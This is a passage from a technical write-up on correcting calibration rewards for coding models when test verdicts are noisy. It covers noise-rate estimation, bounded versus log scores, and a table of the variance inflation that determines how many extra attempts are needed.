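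Underestimating the noise rate is safer because it only keeps part of the original underconfidence. Overestimating it produces overconfidence, which is usually worse for someone merging patches without review. The correction still reduces the error if f̂ is less than about twice the true rate, so the developer should choose an estimate near the low end of the plausible range. Cai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their mathematics experiments, where the backward correction held up when they underestimated the noise and got worse as they overestimated it. The forward correction was less sensitive to errors in f.

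Overestimating the noise rate is dangerous with the log score. If f̂ = 0.10 and f = 0.02, the corrected expected reward for a patch with p = 0.95 rises without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. The guarantee from Natarajan and colleagues covers only bounded losses. The Brier score is bounded, which is a good reason to use it here.

### More noise, more attempts

A correction that is right on average can still be far off for a single attempt. The gap between the corrected scores for a pass and a failure is the original gap divided by 1 − f − g. With p′ as the probability of a pass, the variance of the corrected score is

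[S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² p′(1 − p′) / (1 − f − g)²

Liu and Chen's variance formula has the same squared denominator. The next table divides this variance by the variance with accurate verdicts. The result is also the number of times more attempts a developer needs for an equally precise average:

| f | g | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
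| 0.10 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.3 | 16 | 134 |

Strong models are affected most, because accurate verdicts on their patches would hardly vary at all. For RLCR with g = 0, the corrected reward is only a rescaled version of the ordinary one, so the correction itself doesn't make learning harder. Learning is harder because the accidental failures have already removed information, which a developer can recover only with more attempts or more reliable test runs.
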